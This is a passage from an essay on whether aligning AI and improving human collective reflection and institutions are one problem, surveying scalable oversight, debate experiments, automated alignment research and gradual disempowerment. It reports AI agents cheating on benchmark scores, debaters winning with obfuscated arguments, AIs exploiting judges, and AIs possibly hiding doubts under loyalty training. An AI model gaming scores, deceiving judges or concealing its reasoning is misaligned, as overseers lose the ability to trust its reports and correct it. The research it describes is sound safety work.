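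The real-world results are milder. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the moral, political and religious concepts were in users' messages, using 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people held with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on one website over a year. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. It also turned downwards at each of three dates when a new version of a model replaced an old one. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, all six of their measures pointed to less variety after updates, two of them significantly. They don't know why the drops occurred and call the evidence preliminary. A person can also write about fewer topics without changing any belief, so the data are only indirect evidence about lock-in. They give some reason to watch for the loop but don't provide an estimate of its strength.

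### Philosophical difficulty

Even without corruption, reflection may simply be too hard. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai claims that a good long-term future requires right answers to many philosophical questions that people are bad at answering. He could think of three ways for AI to go well despite this, and other people suggested two more:

- People solve the important philosophical problems in advance and program the answers into the AI.
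- People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, which Dai calls solving metaphilosophy, and program that understanding in.
- The AI learns philosophical reasoning from people, or from simulations of them.
- The world halts technological progress some time after AI arrives and spends thousands or millions of years thinking, perhaps with AI's help.
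- AI systems remain corrigible, meaning that their users can correct them, and enough users care about philosophy to get it right eventually, with no disaster in the meantime.

Dai thinks each of these would probably go wrong somewhere, given competition, poor coordination and fragile human judgement. The target is therefore smaller than it would be if alignment were only an engineering problem.

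One reader called this an argument from lack of imagination. Dai answered that when people keep looking for a solution and every candidate seems hard, that is evidence of a hard problem. Another reader asked whether a pretty good future, rather than the best one, requires so much philosophy. Dai granted a significant chance that it doesn't, but did not want to rely on luck. If ordinary decency and common sense are enough for a future most people would be happy with, the case for a single problem is much weaker.

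Shah was most hopeful about corrigible AI, reasoning that people who care about philosophy would worry about their values drifting, and that their AI would know this and take care. Dai saw three gaps in this reasoning. AI companies compete to please customers, so the customers would have to be careful too. Giving a few overseers the power to refuse customers might corrupt those overseers. And an AI that has to consult people about their values might change those values by asking. Shah thought the overseers and their AI could work on such dangers together, and that the AI could hold back a risky question until they understood the risk.

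In his reply, Shah denies that good reflection has to come before alignment, because an AI that people can already correct could help them reflect later. He does not dispute any of the premises about human values. Whether such an AI could help depends on how good AI becomes at philosophy. Dai expects AI's technical ability to outpace its philosophical ability, partly because customers pay for technical ability, and he notes that working out how philosophy succeeds is itself a philosophical problem. Shah guesses that AI might narrow the gap, since humans can barely do philosophy and leave plenty of room for improvement, but he calls his intuitions on this fragile and probably wrong.

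Dai has since found another reason for pessimism, which is that alignment and philosophical competence may conflict. Philosophers have not settled what values are, so a competent thinker should be unsure. An AI that is unsure about this can't be certain that it ought to serve people, because an objective morality, if there is one, might require it to act against their wishes. Training that rewards firm loyalty could therefore teach an AI to suppress or hide its doubts, and the most loyal AI would then be a poor partner in reflection. The argument assumes that an AI's philosophical beliefs can affect what it does. One commenter suggested avoiding the conflict by having one system do philosophical research without any sense of acting on its own account, another plan on behalf of human institutions, and simple tools follow instructions. The institutions would still have to judge when the planning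 system should act on the research system's conclusions.

### When reflection goes wrong

Premise 3 assumes that reflection improves values, and some philosophical arguments give reason to doubt this. Evolutionary debunking arguments start from the claim that human values were shaped by natural selection, which favors traits that help us survive and reproduce, whether or not they lead anyone to moral truth. Dale and Saad illustrate these arguments with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that somebody once gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you have lost your reason for holding it.

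Some of these arguments target only particular values, such as the desire for retribution or the habit of favouring one's own species. They support premise 2 because they give grounds for thinking those values are mistaken, and they fit premise 3 because people can follow the argument and revise the value. The most ambitious version concludes that all human values are deeply mistaken and cannot be corrected. If so, reflection has no sound starting point. Telling the AI to follow the true moral theory, whatever it is, doesn't help either, because choosing that instruction is itself a value judgement and so is also suspect.

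Dale and Saad say that philosophers dispute all of these arguments, and they consider the sweeping versions arguably the least plausible. An engineer persuaded by an unsound argument could still come to distrust good values, and an AI persuaded by one could abandon the values it had. Dale and Saad prefer a "parliamentary" approach, in which rival moral views share influence over what the AI does.

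In a discussion of Dai's ideas, one reader raised a simpler doubt about reflection. Suppose a grand theory of society implies that a class of people has to die to bring about a golden age. Our gut feeling that this is wrong is correct. The reader held that reflection is the unsafe part of human nature and instinct is the safety check, which directly contradicts premise 3. Dai answered that our instincts were formed by a narrow range of cases. If a game on some future computer accidentally evolved creatures that seemed to have feelings, instinct would be a poor guide to whether it would be wrong to switch the game off. He came to think that instinct and reasoning should check each other. This view is largely compatible with premise 3, since people who compare their reactions with others' have more such checks than a lone theorist does.

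### Reflection by idealised people

Christiano's reply resembles Yudkowsky's. When Dai worried about AI that defers to flawed people, Christiano suggested that it could defer to an appropriate idealisation of them, or to people in some safe environment. Idealised values would then be well defined even if real people never improved. This contradicts premise 4, the claim that the target depends on how well people actually reflect together.

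A critic objected that sheltered people may lack the experience they need. The journalist Christopher Hitchens, for example, called waterboarding an acceptable interrogation technique but quickly changed his mind after undergoing it. Christiano answered that idealised people can choose any experience they think would improve their views. The critic replied that they might not choose to be waterboarded, although the people they decide for would need them to.

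Two further difficulties support a weaker form of premise 4. Real people have to specify the idealisation, including what the imagined people learn, whom they talk to and when they may stop, and each choice is a value judgement. The AI also has to start from the values people have now. Dai pointed out that if those values become corrupted before an AI switches to idealised ones, the damage will probably persist. So the idealisation reduces, perhaps greatly, how much reflection actual people have to get right, but they still have to get some of it right early on.

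### How large the risk is, and who has to prove it

In their 2018 exchange, Dai put the existential risk from well-motivated AI corrupting human values above 20% if superhuman AI arrived within what he called 20 subjective years. Christiano, who ranked this problem well below alignment, asked for a positive argument for so large a risk, then sketched one himself. In his sketch, human values may be so sensitive to people's surroundings that one generation's drift could halve the worth of the future. He thought it perhaps 50% likely that AI would speed up this drift much more than it speeds up understanding of how to prevent it. He added that better understanding now might make a real difference later.

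He had two objections to his own sketch. The first was that once alignment is solved, people who care about drift can largely prevent it by reflecting apart from the competition that drives the rest of the economy. In the extreme case, a person could sit in a sealed room, think at their own pace, and take control of their resources only when ready. This contradicts premise 3, which says people work out their values together. The second objection was that most people don't care whether their values drift, so ignorance of how to prevent drift isn't the main obstacle. Dai couldn't see how this fitted with a low estimate of the damage. If most people don't care, either a great deal will be lost and nobody can stop it, or a change that nobody minds is no loss. The latter view takes a side in the dispute over whether values are discovered or made.

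By 2021 Christiano had moved some way towards Dai's view. He guessed that we would lose about 10% of the future's potential value to failures of deliberation that the wisest people alive could have avoided, and another 10% to harder ones. Dai thought the total was easily over 50%. Christiano still gave the problem lower priority than Dai did, but he now rated it as comparable in importance to AI alignment, with perhaps a tenth or a hundredth of the investment. He had defined intent alignment to exclude this problem, so this was a considerable concession about its importance, though it doesn't change the definition.

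Christiano and Dai each thought the burden of proof was on the other. Christiano saw little evidence that societies slide permanently into worse reasoning. Dai admitted that direct evidence was hard to find, since nobody can observe the far future, but pointed to people he knew, on both sides of American politics, whose reasoning had become much worse within a few years. Christiano's figures imply that nearly everyone will eventually abandon the bad ideas they fall for, and Dai asked what would make them do so. He thought people hold beliefs partly to signal who they are, as they do with clothes, so standards of reasoning drift as fashions do. In the past, competition between societies weeded out some of the worst standards, but a peaceful world full of helpful AI might have nothing to replace that competition.

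A few anecdotes don't show that people's reflection would get permanently worse. Past recoveries are also weak evidence that people would recover when an AI will defend whatever they already believe. Anyone who calls the two problems one has to show that bad reflection would last, while leaving reflection until after alignment is justified only if people would recover from it. Christiano was most worried that people would use AI to bind themselves to a poor view before they had finished thinking, which would make recovery impossible. He therefore leaned towards restricting some kinds of binding commitment, a policy he called paternalistic.

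## The case for one problem: training and checking AI depends on human judgement

The second argument for the joint view is that developers rely on people's ratings to train an AI, so raters who judge badly will produce a badly trained one. Because this argument is about cause and effect, it doesn't depend on how people arrive at their values, and it would apply even if everyone agreed on them.

*AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), argues that training and checking AI depend on human judgement. People curate the training data, supply the preferences a model learns from, audit the finished system and oversee it in use. AI systems are producing more and more behaviour to check, and more of it is too difficult for a person to evaluate unaided. Voudouris and colleagues think the central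 challenge is to amplify human judgement so that it stays reliable, and they name five bottlenecks.

### Five bottlenecks

People's judgement is biased and depends on context. A rater who slightly prefers answer A to answer B may switch to B when a third, worse answer is added, even though the third answer has no bearing on which of the two is better. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in their workshop proposal *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, count this among the distortions that psychologists have studied for decades but that researchers have rarely looked for in ratings of AI. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring human preferences in RLHF is a social science problem*, add that some ratings may record no preference at all. A rater with no opinion still picks an answer, and the developer may then train on that noise as if it reflected a value.

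People also hold different values and disagree about them. One rater might approve of an answer that encourages a young man to take a job abroad, while another marks it down because the man has parents to look after. Neither has made a mistake, so more careful rating won't remove the disagreement.

Human attention is also limited, which led the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in to hand much of their analysis to AI agents. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) models a person giving feedback as a communication channel with a finite capacity. The person forms a simplified picture of what they want, then turns it into a rating, and each step can lose information. No learning algorithm can recover the lost information from the ratings.

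People also have a limited ability to reason counterfactually, or work out what would happen under conditions other than the ones they have in mind. Suppose a rater compares two routes for a delivery robot, a short one along a cliff edge and a longer one inland, and picks the short one while picturing a robot that never slips. If the trained robot is clumsy, it will have learned from that rating to take a route where it is likely to fall.

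The last bottleneck is raters' expertise. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda gives the example of computer code: raters often can't tell whether it will run by reading it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith doubts that clever methods can always close such gaps, saying it seems hard to help average online crowdworkers evaluate new research in string theory.

Some of the remedies that UK AISI wants to test would be familiar to anyone who studies groups: giving more weight to confident raters, pooling several raters' answers, and letting raters talk before they decide. These may not all help. For instance, spending more time on each rating means collecting fewer ratings.

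### Debate

Remedies like these try to make people better judges. Methods of scalable oversight let people judge AI work they could not judge unaided, mostly by changing the task so that one hard judgement becomes several easier ones. One of the best-known proposals resembles a trial, and another resembles an office that divides up its work.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the first in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two copies of an AI take opposite sides of a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which made the better case, and the winner gets the reward. They hope that honesty is the winning strategy, because telling a convincing lie is harder than exposing one.

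In the flooding city, one debater might claim that the barrier will cost less than the wall over fifty years. Its opponent replies that the estimate leaves out maintenance. The first debater points to the line on page 212 of the engineering report where maintenance appears. The judge can check that line without understanding the report.

Irving and his co-authors supported this with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a program that must finish in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, this judge can settle the problems in a class called P. If an untrusted adviser can give it a solution to check, it can settle those in NP, which includes large sudoku-like puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy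 to verify. If two debaters argue before it for a polynomial number of turns, and both play perfectly, it can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Most experts believe PSPACE is far larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

A board game shows how debate can help a judge check a claim that would take too long to check directly. Suppose a debater claims that White can force a win within twenty moves, counting both sides' moves, and each position allows ten possible moves. Checking the claim directly could mean following 10²⁰ lines of play. In a debate, the claimant plays White and the opponent plays Black, and the judge only looks at the final position of the single game they play. The claimant can answer everything the opponent tries if White really can force a win, but otherwise the opponent can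 find a defence.

The theorem needs assumptions that people and real AI systems may not meet. The honest debater could need an impossible amount of computation to play perfectly. The judge must get the final check right. The question must also break down into steps so that a false claim always leads to one that is visibly wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which analyses a person questioning a single model, does not assume that the judge is infallible. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly, and somebody has to estimate both rates for each use.

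The assumption about clean steps failed in early trials with people. According to UK AISI, studies at OpenAI found that malicious debaters could win by using ambiguous language or obfuscated arguments, whose flaws are hard to find. The honest debater may know the conclusion is false but be unable to say where the argument goes wrong. Theorists have since proposed a new form of debate meant to avoid this in some cases, but UK AISI's agenda lists it as untested with human participants.

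### Dividing a question among many helpers

Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei described iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). A person splits a question that is too big for them into smaller ones, gives each to a copy of a weak AI model, and combines the answers. Together, the person and the copies can do more than the person could alone. Developers then train the model to produce on its own the answer the team would have given. The improved model replaces the old copies, and the person uses it to tackle bigger questions.

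If each question splits into ten, four levels of splitting turn one question into ten thousand small ones, and nobody has to understand the whole. In the city example, one helper would price the steel, another would price the foundations, and a third would estimate the effect on shipping. The person would only judge whether their answers fit together.

The 2018 experiments used simple algorithmic problems and a program in place of the person, so they showed that the training loop could work but not that people can divide up real questions well. Small errors also accumulate. If an answer needs a hundred sub-answers to be right, and each is independently right 99% of the time, the whole answer is right only about 37% of the time.

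Amplification also depends on well-behaved helpers staying well behaved when they work as a team. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a study in which teams of AI agents working towards a common goal found solutions that were more effective but less aligned than those of single agents. If that holds generally, testing one helper isn't enough to show that a team of them is safe.

### Experiments with human judges

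Debate experiments before 2025 mostly used reading comprehension, and their results are dated because the models involved were much weaker. Judges answered questions about a story they couldn't read, while the debaters could read it and quote from it. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help. Julian Michael and colleagues, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), had people argue at greater length. Judges answered 84% of questions correctly, compared with 74% under "consultancy", in which a single expert argues for one answer that is wrong half the time. Akbir Khan and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), used language models as debaters. Human judges reached 88%, compared with 60% for people without help.

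In these experiments the debaters' advantage was a text hidden from the judge, so a quotation could often settle the question. An AI that knows more than its judge because it reasons better can't always produce a quotation. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, removed the hidden text. They wrote a hundred pairs of true and false statements on ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over each pair, taking three turns each of at most 100 words. The judges were 507 non-experts across five experiments. About half started with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a mistaken one.

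Judges picked the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. Judges who questioned a single consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%, no better than chance. The improvement from debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the debate group began ten points lower, so some of its rise may be a return towards the average. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions the debaters had not discussed, but the figures (50.6% to 58.4%, p = 1.0) don't support that.

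A judge who is right 57.6% of the time on two-way questions is a poor teacher for an AI, but a crowd of such judges could be a good one. If 101 of them voted, their errors were independent and every question was equally hard, the majority would be right about 94% of the time. Real judges share misconceptions, so the gain would be smaller. In the experiments, weighted voting gave the best human result, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion was less dependable. In panels of similar judges, minorities with the right answer gave in more often than minorities with the wrong answer, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. The pattern reversed in diverse panels.

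This finding about collective intelligence has a direct use in alignment, which makes the two fields look close. However, it concerns only panels of three to seven judges.

Two findings limit how much people should rely on debate. Carro and colleagues describe work in which AI systems trained through debate learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses, although another team found that such training reduced cheating compared with ordinary AI feedback. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best for a given gap in ability between overseer and AI, but success rates fell in all four games as the AI grew stronger.

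### Replacing the raters with AI

If reliance on people limits training, developers can try using fewer of them. Constitutional AI already does this through an approach called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), the approach could provide more data and cover harder tasks than human raters could. It has worked even when the model giving the feedback and the model being trained started as the same model.

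AI judges have biases too. *PromptOps* (2026) lists preferences for answers in a certain position, long or fluent answers, and answers by models of the judge's own family, and adds that choosing a more capable judge does not eliminate these biases. Debate does not reliably help a weak AI judge either. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

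AI feedback lets developers use far fewer human judgements, but people still write the principles the AI judge applies and decide whether it is any good, usually by comparing its ratings with human ones. Each remaining judgement matters more, because a careless principle affects every comparison, not just the few that a careless rater would spoil.

### Letting AI do the alignment research

Developers could also hand the research itself over to AI agents. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known failures to fix. These included sycophancy, deception and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model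 with it for about half an hour, got a score and tried again.

Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed on three to five benchmarks per failure. They combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so a method that did nothing on one benchmark scored zero overall. They kept another benchmark hidden from the agents to check that the improvement was real.

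Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that AI agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on each of ten failures, and that the selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight safety researchers had up to eight hours each to devise a method, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers tackled. The paper doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Starting the agents off with a researcher's idea made no difference.

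In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. After 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, reaches 72%.

This weakens the claim that human judgement is the bottleneck in alignment, at least for failures that people already know how to measure. People still had to decide which failures mattered and which benchmarks measured them, and there are no benchmarks for failures that nobody has noticed. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly resubmissions of the same method in the hope of a luckier score. The monitor and the model it checked were both Claude Opus 4.8, so the count includes only cheating that the model could detect in another copy of itself.

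### Errors that nobody notices

Chen and colleagues chose failures with clear benchmarks partly because of a warning from UK AISI. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) ask what happens when AI agents take over the rest of alignment research. They assume the agents are not plotting anything, but warn that the agents' work might still convince everyone that a dangerous system is safe.

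Their argument depends on what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria for success and which people judge in systematically flawed ways. One example is deciding what a good score on an honesty test implies about a far more capable successor. Nobody can check the answer by putting the successor in a situation where it could do serious harm. Scientists in other fields also make errors of judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, believed in the luminiferous aether, a substance that supposedly carried light, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it. Alignment researchers may not be able to correct their mistakes this way, because the first sign of an over-optimistic assessment could be a catastrophe.

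Bowkis and colleagues concede that human researchers make such errors too. They expect the agents' errors to be harder to spot, mainly because training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. The agents will also make some mistakes that no person would, such as giving a file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested.

Even correct studies can add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the next model is safe as if it is dangerous, and that the starting odds are even. If the papers are independent, their combined evidence favors safety by 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, and the chance of danger falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rest on the same assumption, they may provide little more evidence than one paper, which would leave the chance of danger at about 33%. Treating them as independent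 would be the same double counting that caused lock-in in Qiu and colleagues' model. Agents that share weights, training data and methods are especially prone to this error. Chen and colleagues' experiment shows a mild sign of the problem, since 98% of the methods the agents proposed for sycophancy used a single technique.

Bowkis and colleagues think debate and amplification may not solve the problem, because some of the smaller questions will still need judgement calls on which experts disagree, and the methods have no good way to recombine answers that are uncertain and correlated. In debate, the answers are supposed to fit together as a deductive argument, but an assessment of whether a new AI is safe doesn't have that form.

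The two papers are compatible. Chen and colleagues report results on tasks with a score, while Bowkis and colleagues make an argument about tasks without one and have little data on how common undetected errors are. How much their argument matters depends on how much of alignment research consists of tasks without a score. Carlsmith is reasonably optimistic about automating the empirical part of the research, and less so about the part that resembles philosophy, where he thinks people have a worse record.

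### Whether a few hundred good judges would be enough

Alignment does seem to need better judges, then, at least where everything else depends on them, but it doesn't follow that it needs a wiser society. UK AISI says one can see representative democracy as a special case of its problem, since voters supervise people who know more than they do. But a developer, unlike a democracy, can select, train and pay a few hundred judges, and give more weight to those who turn out to be right. *Human-AI complementarity* sketches a way to write an AI's principles with such a group, in which carefully selected and trained people deliberate over a series of questions, an AI drafts principles from their answers, and the people criticise the draft.

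Relying on experts is harder when values are contested, because experts won't hold the same mix of values as everybody else. But experts can check the facts while a random sample of the public weighs the values. A sample of four hundred people is enough to estimate how opinion divides to within about five percentage points. It would reproduce the public's moral mistakes along with its values, but that objection belongs to the earlier argument that values are still being worked out and doesn't concern the quality of ratings.

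The supply of experts is a better reason to look beyond the panel. The council's hydrologist learned from other hydrologists, in a field where rival groups check each other's work. *Scalable oversight at Resolution* attributes the reliability of science more to independent groups making different mistakes and correcting one another than to any individual's judgement. A panel trained by one company would tend to share that company's blind spots. So alignment probably depends on a healthy scientific community, which is much larger than a few hundred people but much smaller than a whole society. Alignment would probably suffer if experts lost their skills by relying on AI.

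Bowkis and colleagues doubt that selecting and training judges will be enough, even with structured discussion, because human judgement itself is limited. This supports the joint view less than it may seem to, because if the best-prepared people can't follow an argument that a new AI is safe, a better-informed public won't follow it either. An oversight method that works would help, and a small research team could invent one.

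A panel of judges also has no power of its own. Its warnings may never reach anyone who can act on them, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in.

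## The case for one problem: institutions decide how AI is built and used

Companies decide which AI systems to build, markets reward some of those decisions, and states permit or forbid them. The third argument for the joint view is that an AI can do what its operator wants and still make the world worse if these institutions make bad decisions.

Suppose ten boats share a stock of 1,000 tonnes of fish, which grows by 20% each year before the season opens. If each boat catches 20 tonnes, the stock stays at 1,000. Then every owner gets an AI that does exactly what the owner asks, and each boat's catch doubles. The stock falls to 800 tonnes, then 560, then 272, and in the fourth year the boats take the last of it. An owner who kept to 20 tonnes would delay the collapse by about a year and give up half his catch in the meantime. The owners need a quota and some way to enforce it. More obedient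 AI wouldn't help them, and neither would better information about the stock.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) worry about similar conflicts between AI agents that negotiate for companies and governments. Such agents might turn a minor trade dispute into threats of sanctions and cyberattacks whenever that seemed to help their own side. An institution can also go wrong without a rival. A person who joins a social network wants meaningful connection, but the recommendation system records this as engagement, the company counts it as daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue. Each step loses some of what the person wanted. Mark's polarising network, Korinek and Balwit's example of a failure of social alignment, went wrong in this way.

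### Why institutions have needed people

Institutions neglected people's interests long before AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could remove what has limited the damage.

People influence institutions explicitly when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and implicitly because institutions can't run without them. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and workers' pay has taken about 60% of national income for over a century, so companies mostly have to make things people want and pay people to make them. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, any of whom may refuse. Kulveit and colleagues think this implicit influence may matter more than the explicit kind, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

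If AI does most work better and more cheaply, companies that keep people in charge will lose to companies that don't. Wages will stop being households' main source of income, so what households want will have less effect on what companies produce. A state that taxes AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or give in to their demands, and automated police and soldiers won't refuse to break up a protest. Culture could change in a similar way. An ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, but one that AI systems write, spread and consume wouldn't need human followers.

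In the milder version of this scenario, people stay rich but lose their say over where the economy is going. In the worse version, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues stress that society can drift away from human interests in either way even if each AI system correctly pursues the goals somebody gave it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that when a healthy institution steps in for a failing one, it can simply move the problem elsewhere. For instance, a government could tax AI profits and share out the money, which would make up for lost wages. But citizens who used to fund the state would then live on its payments, and the state would gain power over them just as it stopped depending on them.

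Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and historical parallels, and have not measured any loss of human influence so far. Their main parallel is with states that live off oil, which tend to neglect their citizens. Norway is an exception, probably because it was already a democracy when it found its oil. This suggests that a state can stop depending on its citizens without neglecting them, and that the quality of its existing institutions matters a great deal.

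*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. The assumption needs a defence, since chip factories and power grids depend on the same companies and states that are supposedly going wrong. In the milder version, though, those institutions keep working well while serving purposes that have less and less to do with people.

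### Societal uplift

Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this. One of them, Raymond Douglas, proposes a direction in *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory*. He reasons that because almost nobody wants the world to end, people would end it only if they failed to act together, steer their institutions, or work out what was true. A society good enough at all three could avoid almost every disaster of its own making, perhaps permanently. More advanced AI makes such disasters more likely, but it could also make people much better at reasoning and coordinating. Douglas concludes that massively improving both should plausibly be a central strategy for survival, potentially a higher priority than technical alignment.

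The strategy is attractive because people can make useful progress in small steps, a single team can build a tool without permission, and each improvement makes the next one easier. Douglas also claims that a society this capable could avoid the alignment problem for as long as it needed to, presumably by not building dangerous AI until it knew how to build it safely.

He also lists difficulties. Some people would accept a substantial risk from misaligned AI if faster medical research might save their families. Better reasoning may not change their minds, because they aren't making a mistake. Governments would probably need more power to prevent misuse of AI, and citizens would need much more control over governments.

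Douglas also concedes that a dictatorship, or a society controlled by a misaligned AI, could be coherent enough not to destroy itself. He thinks the tricky part is keeping society anchored to what is good. This brings back the question of how people find out what is good, so better coordination alone can't be the goal.

One reader asked what would stop the strategy from producing a few hostile factions, each internally peaceful and mostly clear-headed but wrong about something crucial. This is the fishing problem between groups instead of individual boats. A tool that helps each faction reason and organise may worsen conflict between them, so the strategy depends on coordination across factions and countries, where Douglas expects adoption to be hardest.

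Another reader compared the proposal to the internet. Someone in 1980 who heard about both the internet and the language models of 2025 might well have expected the internet to do more to help people make sensible decisions together, but it made things both better and worse. A third reader, who had been online since the early 1990s, remembered the early internet as surprisingly cooperative and blamed its later decline on companies that measured engagement and found that rage increased it.

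Douglas agreed that current models will have mixed effects by default. He hoped for better this time because the average head of an AI lab is somewhat worried about causing extinction, and because few people control AI, which may make it easier to steer. But a dictator would also want control to be concentrated. And if commercial incentives spoiled the internet, they could also spoil the new tools for improving institutions. A society might then need fairly good institutions before it could benefit much from those tools.

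Readers also questioned whether any level of competence is enough. One thought that improving a society's reasoning is an endless task, and Douglas settled for a tipping point beyond which people can keep solving new problems as they arise. The same reader pointed out that a society might suffer a catastrophe because it failed to understand some technical danger in time, and Douglas accepted that calling all such failures "epistemics" was a stretch. If collective intelligence includes all the knowledge a society needs to survive, it includes the science of alignment, and the claim that the two problems are one becomes true but uninformative.

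### The Federal Reserve and an AI that could replace it

Douglas's list of difficulties includes the possibility that civilisation has its own alignment problem. People are imperfect at keeping institutions open to correction, overseeing institutions that know more than they do, and stopping parts of an institution from pursuing their own goals. AI researchers worry about the same three problems with AI systems.

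A commenter thought the US Federal Reserve should be compared with a future AI that could do the same job with the same powers, rather than with Claude 4, a language model from 2025. The Federal Reserve is much harder to oversee than Claude 4, but it also has much more power and does a much harder job. Compared with that future AI, institutions look very good. The Federal Reserve aims for maximum employment and stable prices, and it basically pursues them within legal and ethical limits. It makes mistakes, but it doesn't use monstrous shortcuts to keep prices stable. If an AI took over the job and behaved equally well, the commenter expected people to say that its builders had solved alignment.

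The commenter's standard of comparison is still useful, although he had misread Douglas, who never claimed that institutions are harder to align than AI. The commenter himself thought they might be. Researchers can't copy an institution to test it, inspect its members' brains, or adjust its behaviour in small steps as training does with a model. Powerful institutions also already exist, so reformers have to start with those.

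The comparison doesn't explain why the Federal Reserve behaves well. Part of the reason, following Kulveit and colleagues' argument, is that its staff can object, resign or talk to journalists, its governors live in the economy they manage, and Congress can rewrite its mandate. An AI with the same written mandate would not automatically come with such staff or governors, so the Federal Reserve's good record is weak evidence about how an automated replacement would behave.

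Douglas thinks solving alignment would only partly solve the problem of institutions. Even if an aligned AI ran the Federal Reserve, somebody would have to decide whom it answers to. If it answered to another institution, people would still have to keep that institution honest. If it answered to some combination of everyone's preferences, people would have to work out how to combine them, which is a different hard problem.

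The flood defence shows how hard that can be. Suppose the residents split into three equal groups. One prefers the wall, then the barrier, then the buyout. Another prefers the barrier, then the buyout, then the wall. The last prefers the buyout, then the wall, then the barrier. Two-thirds of residents then prefer the wall to the barrier, two-thirds the barrier to the buyout, and two-thirds the buyout to the wall. Whichever option the adviser picks, most residents would rather have one of the others. An adviser designed only to obey the residents still needs a rule for choosing among the options, and the residents have to agree on that rule.

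### Aligning AI and institutions together

Edelman and colleagues propose working on AI and institutions at the same time, which they call full-stack alignment. They think both go wrong partly because both record people's values badly. A list of preferences doesn't include reasons, so a person who scrolls through social media out of addiction looks the same as one who enjoys the company of people there. Written principles are often too vague. A chatbot told to be helpful could follow that instruction by giving a student the answers to a take-home exam, refusing, or explaining the ideas behind the questions. Edelman and colleagues want "thick models of value", structured records of what people care about, why, and how those values relate. An assistant, a business and a regulator could then all work from the same record.

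The most developed example in *Full-Stack Alignment* is moral graph elicitation, a method from an earlier study with which it shares at least one author. A language model interviewed people about questions such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion, and asked what they would pay attention to in making the choice. Some people who began by citing the Bible came to talk about giving the girl a chance to consult mentors she trusted. Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by moving from one value to another, and an algorithm used these judgements to pick the wisest values. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought the process and the result were fair, even if their own value had not won.

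That is high agreement on a divisive subject, though people can agree that a process is fair without its answer being right. The method also doesn't include training a model on the winning values, and a company would still need a reason to adopt them. To provide one, Edelman and colleagues suggest intermediaries that bargain for thousands of customers and pay an AI company according to how much its product improves those customers' lives. The intermediary would need a measure of improvement that the company couldn't game. Edelman and colleagues admit that their approach is "still mostly theoretical".

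Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, questions the assumption that values start with individuals. In *Alignment is social*, the abstract of her talk for the machine-learning conference ICML, Hadfield (2025) argues that human societies depend on shared judgements about how to behave, and that AI should be able to follow these judgements as they change. She thinks a fixed document, such as a constitution for an AI, is not enough. Societies get self-interested people to treat each other well without giving them the same preferences, she explains, by using formal and informal institutions to classify behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable. A person in a hurry, for instance, still waits in the queue.

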